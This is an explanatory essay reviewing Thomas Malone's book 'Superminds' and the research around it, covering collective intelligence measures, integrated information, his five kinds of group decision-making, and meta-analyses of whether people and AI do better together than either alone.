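# Thomas Malone's "Superminds": human groups as intelligences that computers join

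## What is a supermind, and can a group's intelligence be measured?

*Superminds* (2018), Thomas W. Malone's book about the intelligence of groups, argues that groups, rather than gifted individuals, have produced almost all human achievements, and that computers will do most good as new members of such groups. Malone is a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founding director of its Center for Collective Intelligence, which he set up in 2006, according to strategy+business. The biography on the center's *Thomas W. Malone* page lists degrees in applied mathematics, engineering and psychology, research at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory and four software companies that he co-founded. His interest in how computers change organisations long predates the book. The Economist's *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts* (2018) cites his 1987 paper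 "Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies", in which he and his co-authors forecast, before the commercial internet existed, that economic activity would move away from hierarchies, with "proportionately more use of markets" to co-ordinate it.

### A definition that lets in a great deal

The opening chapter of *Superminds*, reproduced in Perlego's preview, defines a supermind as "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent". Collective intelligence is the property that makes a group a supermind. Malone then explains the definition phrase by phrase.

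The group may be obvious, such as a construction crew, or fleeting, such as pedestrians avoiding collisions on a pavement. Its individuals can be of any size. A barista is an individual within a coffee shop, the shop is an individual within the neighbourhood's coffee market, and the barista's own brain is a supermind of neurons. "Acting together" means that the individuals' activities connect, even if they don't cooperate or share a goal. Scientists who compete on InnoCentive, a company that runs online contests for technical problems, act together in this sense because they all work on the same problem.

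The word "seem" matters most because superminds exist, Malone writes, "only in the eye of the beholder". An observer has to pick out the group and its members, then assume a goal before judging how intelligently they pursue it. Malone imagines a clever, rebellious schoolgirl who fills in the answer sheet of an intelligence test in the pattern of a flower. Her score would be worthless because the examiners had assumed the wrong goal. The observer can also judge a group by a goal its members don't share. A city official might judge the ice cream trucks in a park by whether visitors find good ice cream at fair prices, though no truck owner is aiming at that. A group doesn't have to succeed to be a supermind, so a start-up that makes intelligent efforts but goes bankrupt still counts.

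This covers a lot of ground. In an interview, Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), in *Superminds*, record Malone extending the term to companies, armies and families, to groups consisting only of computers, and to bees, ants and bacteria. In Asian Management Insights (2023) he calls the definition "broad" himself and adds the global economy. (The book sorts the human cases into hierarchies, democracies, markets, communities and ecosystems.)

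Malone says his definition excludes four empty coffee cups on the ground, because they do not act, and two strangers making their morning coffee in different cities, because their actions are not connected. The second exclusion is shaky by his own rules, since both strangers buy beans and an observer who chooses the world coffee market as the group has connected them. If the observer may choose the members, the connection and the goal, and a group can fail at its goal and still qualify, then nearly any system of interacting parts can be a supermind, and calling a company one adds little. The definition therefore fails to sort groups from non-groups. It is more useful for prompting questions, because once somebody has fixed a goal, how well a group achieves it can be studied empirically.

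Malone also describes collective intelligence more strictly, as a group's ability to do what its members could not have done alone, in *How Human-Computer 'Superminds' Are Redefining the Future of Work*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in the same month as the book. Large groups can fail that test. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the group's output ever beat that of the best individual on MoltBook, a social platform where more than two million AI agents post and comment. The researchers planted agents that posed as ordinary users and posted tasks with known answers. These were very hard exam questions, problems whose clues were spread across several contributors, and simple counting in sequence. The group did worse on the hard questions than single leading models working alone. Most posts drew no reply, even when the task was counting. Agents that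 did engage with the scattered clues often combined them correctly, so the weakness was a lack of interaction more than a lack of ability. MoltBook arguably fails the requirement of "acting together", whether or not it seems intelligent, so that phrase can rule out some groups if someone measures their interaction instead of assuming it.

### Effective at one thing, or at many

Malone defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and divides it into two kinds. Specialised intelligence is the ability to achieve specific goals in specific situations, and general intelligence is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in many kinds of situation. In the book, he equates the first with effectiveness and the second with versatility. In his interview with Guszcza and Schwartz, he illustrated specialised intelligence with his usual example, IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players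 at *Jeopardy!* but could not play tic-tac-toe. He added that even the most advanced AI programs had only specialised intelligence, a description that no longer fits today's language models.

Groups can clearly have specialised intelligence, as a restaurant kitchen does when it reliably gets dinner out. It is less obvious whether they can have general intelligence, because a group that is good at one task might be no better than other groups at a different one. Malone and four colleagues tested whether groups have this general ability.

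### An IQ test for groups

Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores across a varied set of tests. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups.

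In their first study, 40 groups of three strangers worked together for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed, solved visual pattern puzzles, reached a joint judgement on a moral problem, planned a shopping trip under limited resources and typed a text together. The researchers chose these tasks from an established classification of group work so that they would require different kinds of coordination. Each group then played checkers (draughts) against a computer, to test whether the earlier scores predicted performance on a new task.

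Factor analysis extracts the factor from the correlations between every pair of tasks. The five tasks made ten pairs, whose correlations were all positive and averaged .28. The analysis finds the weighted combination of task scores that accounts for as much of the variation in all the tasks as possible. If each task has a variance of 1, the total variance is 5. If every pair correlated at exactly .28, the best combination would account for 1 + (4 × .28) = 2.12 of that 5, or 42 per cent. In the actual data, the first factor accounted for 43 per cent and the second for 18 per cent.

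The baseline for that 43 per cent is 20 per cent, the share a first factor would explain if the five tasks were entirely unrelated, since each task contributes a fifth of the variance. Chance pushes the baseline higher in a small sample. Woolley and colleagues therefore applied a standard check that counted only factors capturing at least 1.38 units of variance, and only the first factor passed. A more conservative extraction method, which excludes variation specific to a single task, lowered its share to 31 per cent. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, gave 44 per cent by the first method and 35 per cent by the second.

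A group's score on this collective intelligence factor predicted how well it did at checkers (r = .52). Neither the average IQ of its members (r = .18) nor the highest IQ among them (r = .13) was a significant predictor. In the second study, the final task was an architectural design problem. IQ predicted how well 63 people did on it alone, but average IQ did not significantly predict how well groups did.

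Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction, which most managers would probably have named first, did not predict the factor. Three other things correlated with it:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with the factor |
|---|---|
| Average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes | .26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −.41 |
| Proportion of women | .23 |

Women in the sample scored higher on the eyes test of social perceptiveness, and that difference statistically accounted for most of the link between the share of women in a group and its collective intelligence factor. Malone suggests that a group may need several people with high social perceptiveness, whatever their sex.

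The researchers observed these characteristics and did not manipulate them, so none of the three correlations establishes a cause. A correlation of .26 also accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation between groups. It is also unclear what the eyes test measures. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that most people score near the test's ceiling and that it partly tests vocabulary. The original team provided some support for this doubt in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), which found that the test predicted the factor equally well in groups whose members communicated only by typed text and could not see each other's eyes.

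### The dispute over the factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that the support for the factor was weak. They objected mainly that a supposedly general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. In the original study, for example, the factor correlated at .86 with the pattern puzzles and .80 with typing, but at .42 with moral reasoning and .38 with brainstorming. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance the factor explained, which was 74 and 64 per cent for the first two tasks and 18 and 14 per cent for the last two.

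They also suspected two artefacts. Groups that aren't trying will do badly at everything, which makes scores on different tasks rise and fall together without any shared ability. Nesting the data within larger units can also inflate correlations. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé thinks that team performance depends on a variety of things, such as leadership and communication, and that managers are always looking for a "silver bullet".

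Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the task correlations and that the data did not support the charge of artefacts, but they agreed that the measures needed work. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave a weightier answer in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted the factor best, ahead of individual skill and group membership.

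Pooling the 22 studies deals with their small samples, but all 22 were the team's own, as is nearly all the favourable evidence. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) gathered 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every affiliated attempt to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Across the eight samples that allowed the comparison, the factor correlated at .26 with performance on separate tasks, half the figure from the original checkers game. Earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between members' average IQ and group performance at .28. In the five samples that measured both on the same groups, it was only .06, though an estimate from so few samples is fragile.

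Some of the failures may come from different tests. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis, who studied groups communicating by text, used three tasks, while the original team used five or more. A general factor is harder to detect with fewer tasks. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, Barlow concluded that performance depends more on what the task requires and how the group communicates than on its members' intelligence. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors, resembling acquired knowledge and abstract reasoning, fitted better than one. But they chose their sample size assuming an effect as large as the original .52, so they could easily have missed the smaller effect that the meta-analysis suggests. Blanchard and colleagues studied pairs solving problems with a single right answer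 and found that individual ability and confidence mattered most, while social sensitivity played only a small role.

Members of the original team have since revised their account. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a pool of the same size, 22 studies and 1,356 groups, and found that a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, explained the data better than the alternatives. It seems safe to say that small groups that do well on one laboratory task tend somewhat to do well on others, but it is much less certain that a single ability explains this. The groups had two to six people working together for a few hours. None of the studies tested a whole company or a market, so they do not directly support the idea that Malone's larger superminds have general intelligence.

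### Is a supermind literally a mind?

The publisher's description of the book opens with the question "Is Apple conscious?" Malone's definition does not address consciousness, since a group can act in ways that seem intelligent whether or not it experiences anything. He has approached the question using integrated information, or phi, which Giulio Tononi and colleagues proposed as a measure of consciousness in brains. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) defines phi as the information a system generates beyond what its parts generate independently. A camera with a million light sensors can register an enormous number of different scenes, but its phi is zero because no sensor's state depends on any other's.

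Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, computed a version of phi for 68 groups of four people who had already taken the group IQ test. Some groups talked face to face with individual microphones, and others used text chat. At each moment the researchers coded every member as 1 (communicating) or 0 (silent). They then asked how much the pattern at one moment told them about the pattern a short time later, about two seconds for the groups that talked, and subtracted what they could learn by splitting the group in two and following each part separately:

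phi = information(whole earlier; whole later) − information(part 1 earlier; part 1 later) − information(part 2 earlier; part 2 later)

The split leaves the two parts as independent as possible, so phi is high when who speaks now depends on what the whole group was doing just before. Phi correlated with the collective intelligence factor at .37, or .29 without one borderline outlier. Using a related formula, Engel and Malone found that, in a set of 999 Wikipedia articles, phi was higher among the editors of the better ones. They also found that phi rose over six years in samples of 100 machines sending traffic across an internet link.

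These results do not show that a group is conscious, because phi was correlated with performance, and a system can perform well without experiencing anything. The correlation may also have a simpler explanation. Phi in the small groups was calculated entirely from the record of who communicated when, and evenness of speaking turns had already predicted the factor in 2010. Engel and Malone list members' relative participation among the alternatives that future work should compare with phi. Their formulas are also approximations, because the theoretical definition requires a complete model of the rules by which a system changes state, which they did not have. In the internet data, the calculation returned no value or an impossible one in 67 per cent of cases until they dropped the least variable machines.

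Even a perfect calculation of phi would not settle whether a company is conscious, because researchers still dispute whether phi measures consciousness, and Engel and Malone themselves describe this kind of complexity as "necessary (but not sufficient)". The latest version of the theory that they discuss, if anything, counts against companies being conscious, because it holds that when one system sits inside another, only the level with the highest phi can be conscious. Apple would therefore need a higher phi than its employees' brains, and Engel and Malone's calculations were already becoming unstable at around 200 machines.

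## How do the five kinds of supermind decide, and where do computers fit in?

In *Human-Computer Collaboration*, Malone (2019) sorts human groups into five kinds by how they make decisions. Hierarchies delegate decisions to individuals, democracies vote, and markets combine agreements between buyers and sellers. Communities reach an informal consensus based on norms and reputations. In ecosystems, the powerful get what they want and the fittest survive.

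### Five ways of deciding

A hierarchy reduces the communication a group needs to make decisions. Problems go up to someone with the authority to settle them and directions come back down, as Malone explained in a podcast for MIT CSAIL Alliances, a programme of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. In a company of 100 people where everyone except the head has one boss, 99 reporting links connect the whole company. If every pair discussed a question, they would need 4,950 conversations. But decisions in a hierarchy draw on what a few people know, and subordinates don't always carry them out because they have their own incentives and ideas.

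Computers can now hold some of the delegated authority. Malone's example in *Superminds at Work* (Asian Management Insights) is Google's search engine. Algorithms make all the operational decisions behind a page of results, and people manage, train and maintain the algorithms.

AI's effect on the people in a hierarchy is less clear. Malone (2019), in *What AI Will Do to Corporate Hierarchies*, expected AI to tighten control in some companies and loosen it in more. Factories needed layers of managers because many people did routine work by standard rules. Once machines do that work, the remaining staff design products and fix unexpected problems, and they often know better than their managers what to do. Malone predicted that they would work in "adhocracies", shifting teams that form around each problem. For example, electricians and mechanical engineers might team up to fix a broken machine.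 But a clothing chain that kept its sales staff might use cameras and AI to supervise them more closely.

Recent reports support only part of this forecast. Fortune (2025) described "AI-first" companies removing layers of management, along with junior and support roles, but a flatter company doesn't necessarily give its remaining staff more freedom. A 2025 column in The Spokesman-Review argued that AI can help teams organise themselves, but that companies will be more tempted to use it to monitor workers and cut jobs, because those gains are easy to get.

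A democracy uses more people's knowledge than a hierarchy does, and counting the votes still gives a clear result. But everyone has to learn about the question, which is partly why governments hold elections only every few years. Computers make it easy to hold frequent votes. They also make it practical to use liquid democracy, in which people vote directly on the issues they care about and delegate their other votes to a person or a computer.

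Making voting easier doesn't make voters well informed, however. Malone's (2010) course slides on when voting fails included the case where the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and referred to the Condorcet jury theorem. By this theorem, if voters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Independence matters too, and Malone warned of "information cascades", in which early votes that others can see have too much influence. Liquid democracy could raise accuracy if people delegate to those who know more. But it also reduces the number of independent judgements, and if a few proxies hold most of the votes, the result will resemble a hierarchy.

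A market's decision about what to produce and who gets it is the sum of many separate deals. Computers already trade alongside people in financial markets, and they can bargain and run online shops with very little human help. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence reports that AI negotiators reach better outcomes when they show warmth, while aggressive ones sometimes secure stronger terms but often reach an impasse. A more basic weakness of markets is that deals reflect the wishes of the people who make them, but not necessarily those of everyone else affected.

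In a community, members follow shared norms and give more weight to people with good reputations. What managers call a company's culture is a community in Malone's sense. His example of a community that computers have joined is Wikipedia, where people and bots edit the same articles, with very good results in his view. Communities can be hard to direct because nobody has the authority to order a change. Malone describes managers who ask for something and find that the communities within their company don't want to do it.

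Hierarchies, democracies, markets and communities all involve some cooperation, but ecosystems do not. Countries, for example, compete in trade, culture and war, and the outcome depends on who has the most power. Malone expects computers to shift the balance of power, which can be good when they spread innovations quickly and bad when armies use killer robots. Nothing in an ecosystem ties power to what most of its members want, so the outcome can easily serve few of them.

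### How superminds nest and compete

Superminds often contain other superminds. A doctor's office is a small hierarchy within a market, and Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's remark that dissatisfied patients will go to "other superminds in the market for medical services". Malone gave Guszcza and Schwartz a political example in which hierarchical governments enforce the laws, elections choose the governments, and the elections in some sense reflect the values of wider communities.

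Superminds can also work against each other. Malone's main example is the social media feed, where an online community shares a platform with an advertising market. Users want to talk and read, but the platform's real customers are the advertisers, who provide its revenue. The company therefore often designs its post-filtering algorithms to maximise advertising revenue, even if that makes the feed worse for users. Malone blames this for harms such as people becoming addicted to their feeds.

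Malone traces the harm to who pays for the service, since the same software could serve a different goal. He suggests that subscription-funded companies would be more motivated to do what their users want. That seems plausible but incomplete, because a subscription business also profits from customers who find it hard to stop. Malone also considers three remedies for fake news. Society could leave the problem to markets, which he thinks hasn't worked well, governments could regulate it, or respected organisations could rate the credibility of news sources.

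### Five kinds of group, or five methods?

Malone says almost all human groups belong to one of his five categories, but also that several kinds usually operate in the same situation. In the podcast, he says every real company has a hierarchy, a kind of labour market and a set of communities. The two claims are consistent only if the categories describe methods of deciding. Even the methods overlap, since delegation defines a hierarchy but also distinguishes liquid democracy from ordinary voting.

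Ecosystems look like a residual category. Malone defines them by power and the absence of cooperation, but power can come from money, votes or reputation, which markets, democracies and communities already use to make decisions. Many of his examples are also conflicts between superminds, whereas the other categories mostly describe how members of one group decide. In his MIT Sloan Management Review article, Malone names only the other four kinds. A complete list still needs a category for wars and other struggles that no agreed procedure settles.

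Malone doesn't rank his five kinds of supermind, and his typology gives little guidance on which method to choose. Crooked Timber's *Cognitive Democracy* (2012) addresses that choice for politics, markets and hierarchies, and argues that democratic procedures have cognitive benefits that other social forms lack. Malone argues that hierarchies need less communication while democracies bring in more knowledge, so cheaper communication makes democracy practical for more decisions. This explains why new technology might change how groups decide, but not which decisions a particular company should put to a vote.

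### From "humans in the loop" to "computers in the group"

Deciding is one of five cognitive processes that Malone thinks any intelligent entity needs, whether a person, a computer or a group. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Supermind Design Primer* (2021) explains how they fit together. A group has to create options before it can decide what to do, and it has to decide before it can act. It creates and decides better if it can sense the world and remember the past, and it can learn to do all of these things better over time.

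Computers can help with any of the five, in four roles that give them increasing control. Malone illustrates them in MIT Sloan Management Review:

- **Tool:** A spreadsheet does what its user tells it to do.
- **Assistant:** Software at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix selects promising items, using data on what customers with similar measurements kept. A human stylist then chooses the five to send.
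- **Peer:** AI Jim, a chatbot at the insurer Lemonade, pays claims that meet certain parameters and refers the rest to human colleagues.
- **Manager:** CrowdForge, a system for dividing up complex tasks, had one online worker outline an encyclopedia article, others find facts for each section and others turn the facts into paragraphs.

Independent readers preferred the CrowdForge articles to articles by a single person. The two sets of articles differed in both the number of writers and who managed them, so the comparison does not show that a computer managed the work better than a human editor would have. Malone also counts traffic lights as managers, so a manager in his sense does not need much intelligence.

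Malone prefers to start with the human groups that already do most things and add computers where they help, which he calls putting "computers in the group". He told Guszcza and Schwartz that people who want to keep "humans in the loop" usually mean that computers will do almost everything, with some people around in case something goes wrong.

The idea draws on the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", in which many simple agents together produce intelligence. In an excerpt from the book, Malone describes how Watson worked out which president was in office when the United States fully recognised Communist China. Some of its thousands of software agents proposed presidents, others searched reference works, and others evaluated the evidence and "voted" for the answers they rated most plausible. The agents correctly chose Jimmy Carter. Malone proposes building similar societies in which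 some of the agents are people.

The two slogans can describe the same arrangement. At Google, algorithms produce the search results and people supervise the algorithms. This is close to having humans in the loop, yet Malone presents it as a supermind with computers in it. The slogans differ mostly in where the designer starts. A designer who starts from the machine will look for gaps that people must fill, but one who starts from the group can also ask how computers might connect its members.

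Malone calls that use of computers hyperconnectivity, meaning connecting people at new scales and in new ways. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that most computer use, from email to social media, was hyperconnectivity and involved little AI. He thought people overestimated AI because intelligent machines are easy to imagine but hard to build. He also thought they underestimated hyperconnectivity, since huge networks are easier to build than to imagine. His description of computer use is dated now that many people use language models for tasks that involve nobody else. MoltBook also showed that connection alone doesn't make a group intelligent.

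His division of labour between people and computers has also dated. In 2018 he expected computers to contribute specialised intelligence and people to contribute general intelligence, because he thought general AI was probably still decades away. In a later interview with Asian Management Insights, he put more weight on people setting goals for computers and using human values to judge the results. That role depends less on people being more capable than machines and more on our wanting people to stay in charge.

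### A strategic plan, worked through

For his fullest example in MIT Sloan Management Review, Malone imagines how Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, could open up its strategic planning. In large companies, this planning usually involves a small group of senior executives, their staff and perhaps some consultants. Malone had no reason to believe Procter & Gamble was doing any of what he imagined.

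The company would create options by running a contest web, a family of linked online contests open to many or all of its employees. Separate contests would produce strategies for brands such as Pantene shampoo and Tide detergent. Others would combine these strategies into plans for hair care or fabric care, and a final contest would combine those into a plan for the whole company. Malone imagines young employees, whom traditional planning would have left out, proposing make-up formulated for customers who upload selfies.

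To help decide among the options, engineers would assess whether each product was feasible, and a prediction market would estimate demand. In Malone's example, a share pays $1 if annual sales of Pantene fall between $1.8 billion and $1.9 billion, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks sales have probability q of falling in that range expects the share to pay q × $1 on average, so she expects to gain by buying below that price and selling above it.

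Suppose the price is 30 cents. A trader who thinks the probability is 40 per cent expects to make 10 cents a share by buying, and one who thinks it is 20 per cent expects to make 10 cents a share by selling. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance. If they balance at 30 cents, the market's estimate of the probability is about 30 per cent. The prices for a complete set of sales ranges should also add up to $1, because exactly one range will be right. If they added up to 95 cents, a trader could buy one share in every range and make a certain 5-cent profit.

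The price is only an approximate probability. Traders who stake more money have more influence on it, and cautious traders may bet less than their beliefs justify. Strategic planning is also difficult, because a share in the sales of a proposed product can't pay out if the company never launches it. The company would have to cancel those trades and refund the money.

For sensing, Procter & Gamble might analyse comments on social networks, test different prices online and install touch-sensitive floors in shops to measure how long customers look at its products. For remembering, software could suggest strategies that have worked elsewhere, such as taking over some of a supplier's tasks, and provide a template for the details.

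A learning loop would then gradually automate the evaluation. For example, experts at a company that competes on quality will usually reject strategies based on low prices. A machine-learning program could learn this pattern and recommend rejection, and once the experts had agreed often enough, it would filter out such ideas without their review. This could undermine the purpose of the contests. Malone worries about losing ideas that look odd at first, as personal computers did in the 1970s, and suggests asking people with a record of spotting breakthroughs early to take a second look at "crazy" proposals. An automatic filter would need that safeguard, because nobody would find out whether the ideas it removed were any good.

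Malone calls the whole system a "cyber-human strategy machine". People and computers might eventually generate and evaluate millions of strategies, but the company's managers would choose from the final handful. The contests and the market would therefore give the hierarchy more information without replacing it.

### Supermind Design

Malone and his colleagues later turned the book's categories into Supermind Design, a method for inventing new kinds of groups. It consists of "moves", which are questions people ask about a problem to prompt ideas. Zoom In, Zoom Out and Analogize are common to many creativity techniques. The other three come from the book. In Groupify, people ask which of the five kinds of group could achieve the goal. In Cognify, they ask which cognitive processes the goal needs, and in Technify, how technology could help.

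The center's primer gives an example that starts with how a doctor can diagnose depression in Japan. Groupify replaces the doctor with a doctor's office. Zooming out twice leads to the healthcare system and then to society, and zooming in leads to communities. Technify turns the communities into online social networks, and Cognify narrows "diagnose" to "sense". Using Technify again gives the idea of machine learning that detects signs of depression in how people communicate online. The idea's accuracy and effects on privacy still have to be evaluated in a separate stage.

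Rick, Giacomelli and colleagues (2023) automated the moves in *Supermind Ideator*, using a language model they had trained further on about 1,600 real cases of organisational innovation. The model also invented cases, including a Swiss logistics company with a platform for retraining workers. The researchers considered this useful for creativity and labelled such outputs "possible (maybe fictitious)". They tried the tool with 40 consultants, designers and other professionals in sessions of about 45 minutes, and most responded positively. The sessions did not measure whether the tool improved anyone's ideas.

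The method assumes that generating many unconventional ideas will lead to a few good ones. A related experiment, summarised in the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Generative AI and Collective Intelligence*, gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 87 designers tested DesignAID, a tool that generates varied ideas in words and turns them into images. They found the generated images more inspiring than an ordinary image search. But making the ideas highly diverse made the generated images only slightly more inspiring, and it made image search worse on every measure.

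## Do people and computers do better together than either alone?

Malone's case for putting computers in the group starts from what he thought people and machines were each good at in 2018. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Computers have only specialised intelligence.
2. People have general intelligence and can supply it to a group.
3. Human-level AI is probably many decades away, so people will go on being needed for this.
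4. Well-connected groups of people and computers will therefore act more intelligently than either could alone.
5. Such groups will find new things to do, so automation is unlikely to cause lasting mass unemployment.

Baskin's *In ‘Superminds,’ an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs* quotes Malone as saying that any normal five-year-old had more general intelligence than the most advanced computers. Malone also guessed that general AI, when it came, would very likely combine many specialised kinds of reasoning, as in Minsky's society of mind, and he saw Watson as a hint of this.

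The fourth step does not follow from the first three alone. Even if people and computers have different strengths, a group benefits from those strengths only if it gives each part of the work to whoever does it better. Whether groups do this is an empirical question, and Malone has spent much of the time since the book trying to answer it.

### Two meanings of "better"

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two tests that a combination of people and AI might pass:

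human augmentation = combined − human

human-AI synergy = combined − max(human, AI)

A positive result means the combination passed the test. Synergy is the harder test, because the person and the computer together have to beat whichever does better alone. Two tasks from one earlier study show the difference. In both, people saw an AI system's prediction before answering, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time.

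| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

AI helped people with the hotel reviews, but AI alone was more accurate than the two together. With the birds, the combination was more accurate than either people or AI alone. Averaging their scores of 81 and 73 would have given only 77, so people must have followed the AI on many of the images where it was right and they would have been wrong.

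The hotel reviews also left plenty of room for synergy. People were wrong on 45 per cent of them and the AI on 27 per cent. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong on 12 per cent of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27), so someone who always knew which to trust could have been right on 88 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

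### From football to meta-analysis

Nagar and Malone (2011) reported early evidence of synergy in *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets*: groups of people and AI agents made more accurate predictions together than either did alone. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions* (Nagar, 2012) describes the experiment in detail. Groups of 15 to 19 people watched video of an American football game, which stopped just before each of 20 plays. They then had three and a half minutes to trade in a prediction market on whether the team would run or pass. In half of the markets, ten simple neural networks traded alongside the people, and in separate sessions the networks traded alone.

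The human markets were right 69.5 per cent of the time, the networks 71 per cent and the mixed markets 83 per cent, where a market counts as right if it put more than 50 per cent on what happened. That is a synergy of 12 points over the networks alone. The networks had data only on the down, the yards needed and whether the previous play had been a pass, while people could also see how the players lined up. Before two of the plays, the attacking team used a formation that fans associate with passing. The human markets put the chance of a pass at 70 and 77 per cent, while the networks put it at 31 and 14.5 per cent, and both plays were passes.

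The result depends partly on the scoring method. The mixed markets won on measures that penalize large errors heavily, but only tied with the networks on average absolute error. All the plays came from one game, and the mixed markets had about ten more traders than the human ones. Nagar offered the experiment only as proof that people and computers can sometimes do better together than either alone.

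Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores and corrects for small samples. If people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means people with AI average about 76.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

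On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people were stronger than AI, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when AI was stronger, the combination did worse than AI alone (g = −0.54). AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 comparisons, so the negative average partly reflects the tasks that researchers chose. The combination beat both people alone and AI alone, a result called synergy, in 44 per cent of the comparisons that involved decisions scored by accuracy.

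The synergy test also assumes that someone knows beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better. Compared with AI alone, whether or not AI did better than people, the combinations scored +0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.62). An organisation that had to adopt one policy for all these tasks would therefore probably have lost nothing by combining people with AI instead of always using AI alone. It would have done better still by finding out which worked best for each task.

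Synergy also varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people chose among options or gave a number and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The positive average comes from only 34 results, and the true value could be zero, but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

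Dividing work between people and AI helps only if each gets the part it does better. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, an AI model classified an image if its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and passed the other images to a person. Together they were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for AI alone. In another, AI drafted summaries for people to edit, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote unaided.

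### Does generative AI change the result?

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) studied generative systems, which produce text, images and other content, and by October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35, much the same pattern as before. This is a little surprising, because average synergy in the earlier analysis had risen from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023. The newer experiments provide no evidence that the improvement continued.

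The estimate of synergy is much weaker than the estimate of augmentation. It rests on 171 results from 54 experiments, because the other 91 per cent of the results lacked a measure of how AI did alone. Removing outlying experiments shrinks the synergy estimate to −0.20. The estimate of augmentation may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger effects, which would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Results also varied so much between experiments that neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace.

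Some of the secondary findings changed. In 2024, showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no detectable difference, but in the newer experiments it was associated with greater augmentation. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with more augmentation and more synergy, which fits the researchers' earlier hunch. But they had not assigned these features at random, so the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

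*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of people and computers dividing work. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, following a plan the researchers had preregistered. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model also checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers regard their own audits as a sanity check, and errors that both companies' models make could still have gone unnoticed.

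### Pairs and larger groups

Malone's book is about groups, but the 2024 analysis took the individual person as its unit and did not record group size. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The criteria for the 2026 update also describe a human working with an AI system. Both analyses are therefore better evidence about people taking advice from a machine than about companies or markets that include computers.

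Experiments with larger groups have been more encouraging. Malone has long used the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors diagnose written cases, as an example of a supermind. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024) added answers from five language models to 40,762 sets of diagnoses that physicians had given there for 2,133 cases. Each doctor or model ranked possible diagnoses, which earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The researchers weighted each model's points by its accuracy on a separate set of cases, but gave all the physicians the same weight, based on their average accuracy on those cases. The diagnosis with the most points became the group's first choice.

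The mixed groups beat groups of only physicians and groups of only models. The five models combined had outperformed 85 per cent of the physicians, which is the situation where the meta-analysis found losses. The synergy arose because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a single physician included it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases.

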